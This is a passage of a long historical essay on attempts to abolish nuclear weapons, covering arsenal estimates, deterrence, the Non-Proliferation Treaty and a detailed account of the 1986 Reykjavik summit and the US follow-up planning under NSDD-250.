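# Efforts to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, from the Reykjavik Summit to the Prohibition Treaty, and Their Bearing on an AI Ban

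## Nuclear weapons, deterrence and the treaties that manage them

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in 1945 and that August dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki, in Japan. No country has used one in war since. Governments have mostly dealt with the danger by keeping the weapons and relying on treaties, doctrines and habits to prevent their use. A smaller group of leaders, retired officials, diplomats and campaigners has wanted to abolish them. There have been three main attempts to do so since 1986, but nine states still have nuclear weapons.

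Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, notes in the magazine Asterisk that people often invoke nuclear weapons when they argue about advanced AI. Proposals to ban such AI raise some of the same questions as nuclear treaties, about who must agree and how anyone would check compliance.

### Who has the weapons, and how many

The estimates below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has since updated it to the beginning of 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles. The totals also include retired warheads that are still intact and awaiting dismantlement.

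| State | Usable warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

About 4,000 of these warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that 2,100 to 2,200 of them are on high alert. The SIPRI and Federation figures agree closely, but the same analysts produce both, so neither is an independent check on the other. Governments also publish less than they used to. Britain stopped disclosing its numbers in 2021 and France in 2026. New START, the treaty capping US and Russian long-range forces, required the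 two countries to exchange public data on deployed warheads and launchers. They stopped doing so in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The figures for Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are rough at best.

The world total has fallen by roughly 83% from its peak of about 70,300 in 1986. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, but the number of usable warheads is rising. SIPRI estimates that it rose by about 130 during 2025, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts that as the ninth yearly rise in a row.

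### Deterrence and extended deterrence

The main justification for keeping nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Analysts at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, distinguish this threat of punishment from deterrence by denial, in which the defender persuades an attacker that the attack would fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment because no state can reliably stop a large missile attack.

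Deterrence, if it works, depends on what the attacker expects. The attacker has to believe that enough of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike to do terrible damage, so states hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in silos. The attacker also has to believe that the victim's leaders would really fire. Having weapons that survive isn't enough to establish this, because retaliation after deterrence has failed would no longer save the people the threat was meant to protect.

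It is hard to establish whether deterrence explains the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because there is little evidence of why an attack did not happen. Recent cases can be read either way. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks the conflict challenges the logic of deterrence. A defender of deterrence could answer that it kept the fighting short. The members of the 2017 prohibition treaty went further than Haggag on 4 December 2026, when they adopted a declaration calling deterrence a "fallacy", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026).

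Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to use its deterrent on behalf of allies. The United States has made this promise to more than 30 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). During the Cold War, the promise included using nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces attacked Western Europe. This threat was harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on American cities, because a president would be risking those cities to defend an ally's. The United States stationed nuclear weapons on allied soil partly to make the threat believable. It had more than 7,000 in Western Europe by 1966, according to *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026), a history of the policy by a former US defence official. About 100 bombs remain there.

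The American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons gives them less reason to build their own, and the Congressional Research Service describes this as one of the promise's purposes since the 1960s. But it also requires a bigger arsenal than defending the American homeland alone would. Rühle (2026) defends the policy in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, but recalls that some arms controllers wanted to end it because it kept Washington from ever seriously considering the elimination of nuclear weapons. Van Hooft (2026) reports in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that China, Russia and countries in the Global South instead complain that the guarantees undermine the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading.

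These claims are compatible. The guarantees probably helped keep some capable allies from building nuclear weapons, but they also gave about thirty governments without such weapons a stake in the American arsenal. Abolition would take away their protection too, and they are already uneasy about relying on it. The Trump administration wrote in its 2026 National Defense Strategy that allies would take "primary responsibility" for their own defence. Officials in Japan and South Korea have publicly discussed nuclear weapons, though both governments still say they do not want their own.

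### Arms control and abolition

Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons that the parties keep, while abolition would eliminate all nuclear weapons and legally ban making them again. An arms control treaty can succeed and still leave thousands of warheads in place. Its negotiators usually want each side to keep a secure deterrent, because they believe a state confident that its weapons would survive a first strike has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Abolition would remove that deterrent, so its supporters have to explain what would keep the peace instead.

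People who want to eliminate nuclear weapons disagree about whether arms control leads to that goal. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the prohibition treaty's review conference, Libby Flatoff asked for a freeze on the largest arsenals and new US-Russian talks as first steps towards elimination. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, denied at the same conference that anyone can manage such weapons responsibly.

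The arsenal figures give some support to both. States made an 83% cut without abolishing nuclear weapons. But abolition has not come visibly closer, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that all nine nuclear-armed states now appear committed to keeping their weapons indefinitely.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The central treaty for managing nuclear weapons is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, although France and China at first declined to join. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it can build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined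 and later announced that it was leaving.

In Article I, the five agree not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The rest agree in Article II not to make or acquire them, and in Article III to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV protects everyone's right to civilian nuclear power. The five therefore keep their weapons for now, while the others agree to go without. In return, the others get the commitment in Article VI, along with civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours.

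Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on measures for nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for "general and complete disarmament", which would cover other weapons too and be strictly supervised by an international system. The words "at an early date" apply only to ending the arms race, so the article sets no date for disarmament. The duty to negotiate falls on every party, including those without nuclear weapons. How much more the parties must do is disputed, and the legal study *The Meaning of Article VI* calls the nature and exact scope of the obligation uncertain.

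Article VI exists because states without nuclear weapons wanted something in exchange for forgoing them. Declassified American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018) trace the article to these states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico proposed language on disarmament, and the superpowers' negotiators backed it to win votes for the treaty.

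The non-nuclear states have few ways to set a deadline for keeping the promise. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT can veto any amendment to it. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the non-nuclear states some leverage over its renewal, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. A dissatisfied state can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. American officials worried about this exit from the start. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* includes warnings that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly arm.

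In the NPT era, nuclear weapons have spread less than almost anyone predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. The record on disarmament is much poorer. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, which SIPRI regards as a blow to the "grand bargain".

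The bargain may not be what holds the system together. Robichaud's account in Asterisk gives most of the credit to security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. If that is right, many states stayed non-nuclear for reasons of their own, and the nuclear powers could neglect Article VI for decades without setting off a rush to arm, though they may not be able to neglect it forever.

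### Why reducing a risk differs from ending it

Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who chaired the prohibition treaty's review conference, argued there that it "defies credibility" to think states can keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, by design or by accident. The underlying point is that small risks accumulate over time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through 40 years without a war is then 0.99^40, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one war. For a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, the 40-year chance would still be about 18%.

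| Illustrative yearly chance of nuclear war | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.5% throughout | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 1% for 20 years, then zero | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The last row shows an endpoint, where the danger has been ended rather than just reduced. Its cumulative risk at 40 years equals that of the halved-risk case, but only the halved-risk total keeps rising after that. Halving the risk still helps a great deal, because the total would take about 80 years to reach 33%, instead of 40.

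The true annual risk of nuclear war is unknown. If it were a constant 1%, the chance of going the 81 years since 1945 without one would be about 44%, so the record doesn't rule out a risk that high, though it fits a far lower one better. The risk is also unlikely to be constant or independent from year to year, since crises cluster and a close call may make leaders more or less careful.

Different assumptions can also change the conclusion. If the yearly chance began at 1% and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18%, however long the weapons remained. Management could then do as well as the endpoint in the table, but only if the improvement never stopped. The zero in the last row is also an assumption. A disarmed world would still know how to build the bomb, and a race to rebuild it in a crisis might itself be dangerous. The case for abolition therefore also requires showing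 that zero would last and that getting there wouldn't raise the risk too much.

Since 1986 there have been three main attempts to reach an agreement abolishing nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, whose two countries held nearly all the world's warheads, discussed eliminating them. The Global Zero campaign, which began in 2008, drew up a plan for abolition by 2030 that required every nuclear-armed state to join. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on their own. It bans the weapons for its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. For each attempt, the questions are exactly what its backers proposed, whose agreement they needed, and where it stopped.

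## The Reykjavik summit, October 1986

On 14 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for ten months, wrote to President Ronald Reagan with a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. He announced it the next day. Nine months later the two men met in Reykjavik, and on the second afternoon they told each other that they could get rid of all their nuclear weapons. They left without an agreement because they could not settle where the United States might test missile defences.

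### Gorbachev's plan and what Washington made of it

The plan had three stages, which the National Security Archive sets out in *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), a collection of declassified documents:

- Over five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons, the long-range ones that could reach each other's territory. They would also agree to remove all medium-range nuclear weapons from Europe.
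- From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals. All the nuclear powers would eliminate their tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and stop nuclear testing.
- From 1995, they would eliminate everything that was left.

Gorbachev also wanted a ban on weapons in space and strict observance of the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement in which the two superpowers limited their defences against ballistic missiles. These conditions would have constrained the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to research ways of shooting down missiles in flight, partly from space.

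The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, whose chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had ordered a draft in the spring of 1985. The drafters saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept, but expected the proposal to win propaganda points and strengthen the Soviet negotiating position. According to General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously and thought Reagan might agree to it. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev writes that by adopting the generals' own draft, Gorbachev "trapped" them into supporting deep cuts.

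American officials disagreed about how to respond. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought Gorbachev was trying to kill SDI. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, told Reagan that the plan used his own vision of a nuclear-free world as "bait". Reagan liked the plan, and his adviser Paul Nitze recalled him asking why they should wait until 2000. But Reagan's formal reply in February addressed only the medium-range missiles, and Gorbachev came to believe the West had dismissed the whole plan as propaganda.

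American officials were still underestimating Gorbachev that autumn. When he proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London in September, they took it to be preparation for a full summit in Washington. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) contains the briefing papers. On 4 October a National Security Council expert predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan would have to "smoke" him out. The same day in Moscow, Gorbachev told his team that he wanted a position with "breakthrough potential", and said several times that the ultimate goal was the total liquidation of nuclear weapons. In Secretary of State George Shultz's briefing book of 7 October, the best result considered possible was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

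The delegations were just as mismatched. Gorbachev brought Akhromeyev, who had the authority to make a deal, while the Americans brought no senior military officer, as Blanton and Savranskaya point out in a later article, *Reykjavik*. They also quote a State Department paper on the summit's lessons, which contains an admission of "how poor we are at guessing what the Soviets will do".

### What the two sides settled first

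The leaders held four sessions on 11 and 12 October. American notetakers wrote memoranda in indirect speech, while the Soviet transcripts, which a Moscow journal published in 1993, are in dialogue form. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the two records and found differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) covers the first session. Reagan suggested an interim limit of 5,500 warheads, the figure from the briefing book. Gorbachev then presented a much bigger package. Each side would halve its strategic weapons, and the Soviet cuts would include a substantial share of the heavy missiles that worried the Americans most. Both would remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would stop insisting that British and French weapons count towards the total. Neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for at least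 ten years, and both would test space weapons only in laboratories during that time. Gorbachev also wanted negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, and he offered on-site inspections.

That afternoon Gorbachev gave Reagan a sheet of figures on the two arsenals and proposed cutting everything on it in half. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan found the idea interesting but objected that the Soviet Union would still have more, and he wanted experts to look at it. Gorbachev replied that years of expert talks on limits and sublimits had led nowhere and that the two of them should decide.

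Akhromeyev and Nitze then led their experts in talks through the night. The Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), shows how they turned "half" into specific limits. Akhromeyev first wanted each country to halve each type of weapon it had, which would have left unequal totals. Nitze refused to discuss unequal levels. After a break to consult Gorbachev, Akhromeyev accepted equal ceilings of about 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. As a concession to the Americans, who had the larger bomber force, a bomber carrying only gravity bombs and short-range missiles would count as one warhead, no matter how many weapons it carried. The experts made no progress on missile defence.

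On Sunday morning the leaders agreed to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe and let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviets in Asia and the Americans on their own territory. They could not agree on the ABM Treaty or nuclear testing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Gorbachev suggesting that they stop there and Reagan asking whether they were really going to leave with nothing. They decided to meet once more that afternoon, and Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, spent the lunch break looking for wording.

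### From strategic weapons to all nuclear weapons

The final session ran from 3:25 to 6:50, with an hour's break. Its two main sources are the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), which is the American memorandum, and *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's English translation of the Soviet transcript. Both give the text of the competing drafts. The table compares the Soviet draft with the final American one, which Reagan read out after the break.

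| | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive weapons | Halve strategic offensive weapons |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic offensive weapons | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Work on defences in those years | No testing of space components in space; research and testing in laboratories only | Research, development and testing "which is permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
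| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

Gorbachev immediately asked why the American draft covered strategic weapons in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the second. Both sides used "strategic" to mean land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, so the American wording exempted bombers from the second cut.

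A ban on ballistic missiles alone would have favoured the United States, because it would have removed most of the Soviet strategic force and left the Americans with their bombers and the cruise missiles they carried. Nitze had put the American force at about 550 heavy bombers, although Reagan said that only 200 or so still worked, and Akhromeyev had said that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350. Reagan had argued the day before that missiles were different because they arrive within minutes and cannot be called back, whereas bombers are slow and have to get past Soviet air defences, so they are of little use for a surprise attack. Gorbachev had answered by asking what would happen if the missiles were gone and planes with nuclear weapons were still flying.

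Reagan did not defend the distinction this time. He said there must have been a misunderstanding, and that he had received a message during the break that the Soviets mainly cared about ballistic missiles. Shultz pointed out that the Soviet wording had a gap too, since "strategic" left out shorter-range ballistic missiles. He suggested eliminating all strategic weapons and all ballistic missiles. Gorbachev still wanted the same wording for both five-year periods and thought they could sort it out later.

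Reagan then went further than either draft. In the Soviet transcript, he asked whether they meant that "all nuclear explosive devices would be eliminated" by the end of the ten years, including bombs, battlefield weapons and cruise missiles. Gorbachev replied, "We could say that, list all those weapons." In the American memorandum, Reagan said that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him, and Gorbachev said that they could do it. Shultz responded, "Let's do it," in almost identical words in both records.

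Reagan then proposed that the negotiators in Geneva turn this understanding into a treaty, which Gorbachev could sign on a visit to the United States. The records differ slightly on Gorbachev's reply. The American notetaker wrote that he agreed, while in the Soviet transcript he said "Well, all right" and called it a chance for an agreement. In both accounts he went straight on to the ABM Treaty. He had said all along that his proposals were a package, so his agreement to abolition depended on getting his terms on missile defence.

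The exchange also concerned only the United States and the Soviet Union. The January plan had a stage for Britain, France and China, but neither draft at Reykjavik mentioned them. Reagan had predicted that morning that once the two superpowers were on their way to zero, they could stand "shoulder-to-shoulder" and tell the others to disarm, and that hardly any country would refuse. Gorbachev agreed, and neither of them asked what would happen if a country did refuse.

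Some American officials seem to have regretted the exchange. The National Security Archive, in *The Reykjavik Summit 40 Years Later* (2026), concludes that the American side tried to edit abolition out of the historical record. Officials prepared two versions of the memorandum on the final session, which was unusual, but the second still contains the exchange. The evening after that session, in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan described his offer as eliminating all ballistic missiles by 1996.

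### Why one word stopped the deal

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that defences make an arms race worse. If one side can shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other side has a reason to build more. The treaty therefore let each country keep only a small ground-based system of up to 100 interceptors and left both exposed to retaliation. Gorbachev told Reagan that earlier leaders had spent years reaching this conclusion. Reagan found the result uncivilised, because the only protection it offered civilians was a threat to kill other civilians.

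Both governments agreed that the treaty allowed research, but they disagreed about testing new kinds of defence. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying space-based systems, and the Soviets read this to include anything that SDI might produce. The Reagan administration relied on Agreed Statement D, a text attached to the treaty, under which the two sides would discuss limits on any new systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. American officials inferred that they could develop and test such systems, even in space, as long as they did not deploy them. Nitze cited both provisions in the overnight talks. Akhromeyev accepted that the American work on land-based defences was legal, but said that nothing in the treaty excused the work on space-based ones.

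The American draft, which referred to testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty", would have left this dispute unresolved, because each side could have signed it and kept its own interpretation. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratory" in the text because it would have settled the matter in his favour. According to the American memorandum, he would allow mockups, prototypes and samples as long as they stayed indoors. Reagan replied that after the laboratory stage "you must go outdoors" to try things out. He had a point, since engineers can't find out indoors whether an interceptor will hit a missile in flight. With the word in the text, the United States would have reached 1996 with designs and components but no tested system, and would have needed years of trials before deploying anything. Without it, the Americans could have run the trials during the ten years and been ready to deploy at the end.

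Reagan argued that defences would be insurance. After the First World War, he said, countries outlawed poison gas, but people kept their gas masks, which was a good thing because the gas came back. He warned that someone like Hitler or the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi might bring back nuclear missiles in the same way. He also thought the timing should reassure Gorbachev. The United States would deploy nothing for ten years, or ten and a half counting the notice it had to give before leaving the treaty, and by then there would be no Soviet missiles for a shield to stop. He couldn't see why anyone would object to a defence against weapons that no longer existed, unless they planned to hide some. He offered to let Soviet observers watch the tests and to share the technology if it worked.

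Gorbachev was more worried about the years in between. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence could destroy 500 warheads. It would stop one in twelve of the 6,000 that each side would have after the first cut. If the Soviet Union had got down to 600 on its way to zero, the same defence would stop five in six. It could stop an even larger share if an American first strike had already destroyed many of the 600 on the ground. A defence that hardly matters against a large arsenal could therefore be decisive against a small one, and Gorbachev was being asked to shrink his arsenal while the Americans perfected their defence. He said he needed a secure rear during the reductions.

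Reagan's promise not to deploy anything for ten years answered this only if Gorbachev believed that the United States would keep it and that both sides would be at zero when it expired. The insurance argument didn't help on the second point, because if it was realistic to worry that someone would hide or rebuild missiles, Gorbachev had to consider that the United States might do so, and it would also have the shield.

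Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's offer to share SDI either. He said the Americans would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milk factories, and that giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared. He probably meant it, but Blanton and Savranskaya write that no member of his cabinet believed the United States could or would share SDI. They have also suggested that Gorbachev should have accepted the offer anyway, which would have left the United States to deliver on it.

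### Critics at home

In the last hour both men turned from strategy to their own political problems. Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. According to the American memorandum, he told Gorbachev that the right wing and some respected journalists were already "kicking his brains out", and that Gorbachev had no such trouble because his critics went to jail. Gorbachev interrupted to say that Reagan should read what Soviet newspapers were printing. In the Soviet transcript, Reagan said that giving Gorbachev what he asked for would "hurt me badly at home", and that people would say he had capitulated.

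Gorbachev answered that nobody would dare to criticise Reagan for such an agreement. But he had the same problem himself. If he went back to Moscow having agreed to disarm while the Americans tested weapons in space, he said, people would call him a fool and an irresponsible leader. The American notetaker wrote "dummy" rather than "fool" and included the Russian word, *durak*. Gorbachev had reason to worry. After the summit he told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the generals were "hissing among themselves" about his concessions.

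Reagan complained that Gorbachev was throwing away a historic opportunity over one word. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and Reagan then asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not one to let the United States test a space defence while the Soviet Union was destroying its missiles.

Reagan also asked whether Gorbachev could suggest a different word. Gorbachev replied that he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Taken literally, that was a smaller demand than confining all the work to laboratories, since it would have allowed tests on the ground and in the air. But earlier in the session he had ruled out tests in the air too, and according to the American memorandum, he followed the offer by repeating the sentence from the Soviet draft that contained "laboratories".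 Reagan didn't ask which of the two demands he meant. Less than three weeks later, too late for a deal at Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would accept tests on the ground and in the air.

The American and Soviet records end differently. In the American version, Gorbachev says his conscience is clear, Reagan stands up, and they collect their papers. Gorbachev sends his regards to Nancy Reagan, and they shake hands on the steps outside. The Soviet version, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), is more bitter. Reagan says, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." Gorbachev says he did want one and had done everything he could, if not more. Reagan says he doesn't know when they will have another chance like this, and Gorbachev says he doesn't either.

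Both endings could be accurate, as the harsh words may have come just before the polite ones. But each side had reasons to be selective. An accusation from Reagan supported Gorbachev's claim that the Americans were to blame, while American officials did not want to record their president losing his temper. The two records agree on the issue that ended the talks.

### Explanations of the failure

Both leaders blamed SDI for the summit's failure, and the transcripts partly support this. The two men had agreed on the cuts in strategic weapons, the medium-range missiles and the ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty, and Gorbachev said repeatedly that he would sign as soon as Reagan accepted the limit on SDI testing. It is much less clear why SDI mattered so much to Gorbachev. He told Reagan on the first day that it was not a military concern and that the Soviet Union would respond to it in a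 different way. Soviet scientists had advised him that it probably wouldn't work and that decoys and extra missiles could defeat it cheaply. In March he had told the Politburo that it was "time to stop being scared" of it.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces who was a student in Moscow at the time, thinks the dispute was "rather trivial". In *Watching Reykjavik from Moscow* (2026), he points out that the two sides had already agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and that nobody ever properly defined "laboratory". The United States had no grand missile defence to deploy ten years later, and it still has none after forty.

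Podvig argues that Gorbachev needed the limit on SDI to resist his own defence industry, which saw SDI as an opportunity. One missile defence designer told Podvig that his colleagues had reacted to Reagan's announcement with "Now we are in business!" In July 1985, the government approved a long list of weapons programmes that the industry presented as a response to SDI. Gorbachev had been in power for only a few months and was not yet strong enough to stop them. An American promise to keep SDI in the laboratory would have let him tell the heads of the industry that there was nothing left to respond to.

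This fits what Gorbachev said at the summit. On the first afternoon he told Reagan that it was hard to convince his people and allies to accept reductions while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed, and his remark about being called a fool also supports this explanation. It also explains how he could want limits on a system he didn't much fear. Podvig offers it as his own view, though, and he may understate the economic motive. He doubts that the cost of the arms race was Gorbachev's main reason for seeking disarmament, but before the summit Gorbachev warned his aides that another round would be "beyond our power" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. The two motives are compatible, since the industry's programmes would have made up much of the cost of another round.

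The word "trivial" also relies partly on hindsight. In 1986 neither leader could be sure that SDI would fail. If both had known that there would be nothing to deploy in 1996, Reagan could have given up outdoor testing without losing much, or Gorbachev could have allowed it.

Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on trust. During the overnight talks Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on the United States, told Nitze that cutting offensive weapons while building a new defence would demand "an exceptional degree of trust", and that the Soviet side could not accept it. Savranskaya and Blanton call this the summit's epitaph. Reagan distrusted the Soviets too. He remarked on the first day that the weapons would be no problem if the two sides could deal with the causes of their mistrust. He suspected that the Soviets might bring missiles out of hiding, and he kept returning to a radar at Krasnoyarsk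 in Siberia that he said already violated the ABM Treaty.

Reagan and Gorbachev were ready to make other large cuts without much trust, and Gorbachev was relying on inspections for those. But inspectors could only have told him what the Americans were doing at the time, not what they would do with a tested defence after 1996, which was what worried him. The trust explanation is therefore strongest on the point where the talks broke down, even though lack of trust is an easy explanation for any failed negotiation. It is also compatible with Podvig's explanation, because a leader who can't be sure of the other side's intentions will find it harder to overrule his own generals and weapons designers. I put most weight on these two explanations together, and less on SDI as a military threat.

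Reagan and Gorbachev were less close to abolition than all of these explanations imply. They nearly signed an agreement, but the text that Gorbachev was ready to sign in two minutes covered only strategic weapons, and nobody had drafted a sentence about eliminating the rest. Reagan proposed leaving that to the negotiators in Geneva. If he had accepted the word "laboratory" that evening, the negotiators would have had instructions to write a treaty abolishing the nuclear weapons of two countries, and both leaders would have had to defend it at home.

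## What happened to the Reykjavik proposals in Washington, Moscow and allied capitals

On 3 November 1986, three weeks after the summit, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 250 (NSDD-250), a top-secret order for his military chiefs to plan for a world without ballistic missiles by 1996. Under the order, the United States would keep its nuclear bombers, cruise missiles and artillery shells. Reagan had told Gorbachev he would be willing to eliminate those too, but that exchange is missing from the directive's long account of the summit.

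### From all nuclear weapons to ballistic missiles

Critics in Washington complained that Reagan had offered to give up missiles without properly consulting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. On 27 October their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, asked for guidance on how to study the idea. Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff, who had been at Reykjavik, drafted most of the guidance. In a covering note, *NSDD on Post-Reykjavik Follow-up Activities*, he explained which comments he had rejected. Crowe had wanted the Chiefs to consider whether eliminating the missiles in ten years was the right goal, and he thought the budget limit was too tight. Weinberger had tried to "walk-back central elements of the President's decision".

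The State Department has since published the full order as *National Security Decision Directive 250*, in its series Foreign Relations of the United States. In the order, Reagan called Gorbachev's final draft "clearly unacceptable", partly because it would have eliminated all strategic forces. He defended removing only missiles by building on his argument at Reykjavik that bombers are of little use for a surprise attack. He now added that removing only missiles would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker can predict the damage from missiles, which is largely a matter of physics, but not how bomber crews will perform.

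The Chiefs had to plan within several limits:

- The overall risk to the United States would stay "generally constant".
- Defence spending would grow by no more than 3% a year after inflation.
- NATO would keep its existing strategy, including the option of using nuclear weapons first.
- The United States would be able to stop the process safely at any step if the Soviets cheated.

Officials gave the public a similarly narrow account of the summit. In October an American spokesman said that the two sides had discussed destroying all nuclear weapons, but that the United States had "never formally tabled" the idea (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position*, 1986). This was true of the written American drafts but omitted what Reagan had said aloud.

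Reagan seems to have repeated it to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, by telephone after the summit. According to the British *No.10 record of conversation (MT-Reagan phone call on Reykjavik summit)*, he told her he had offered to delay missile defences for ten years in return for eliminating all American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The editors of Thatcher's archive find this impossible to reconcile with the American record. *Рейган поддерживал радикальный план СССР* (2026), an article in the Russian history magazine Rodina, offers an explanation. It says that American officials cut Reagan's enthusiastic remarks about disarmament from their record of the call, and that the British refused to approve the edited version. The article relies on a news agency's report of documents from the National Security Archive.

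In December, Reagan told the Joint Chiefs that the Soviets had brought up the idea of eliminating all nuclear weapons, but in both transcripts of the final session at Reykjavik, Reagan raised it himself. National Security Council staff had drafted talking points for the December meeting that included what Reagan had actually said. Savranskaya and Blanton found that Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, did not forward them.

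### The Joint Chiefs' study

The Chiefs first had to define constant risk, and they required that American strategic forces still be able to do as much damage to the Soviet Union as in 1986. Keel told Reagan that this was a "narrow interpretation" of his order. In his memorandum, *Initial JCS Report on Eliminating Ballistic Missiles*, Keel warned that it would push the analysis towards counting weapons and targets, and that the Chiefs might overlook how much harder it would become for the Soviets to plan a successful attack.

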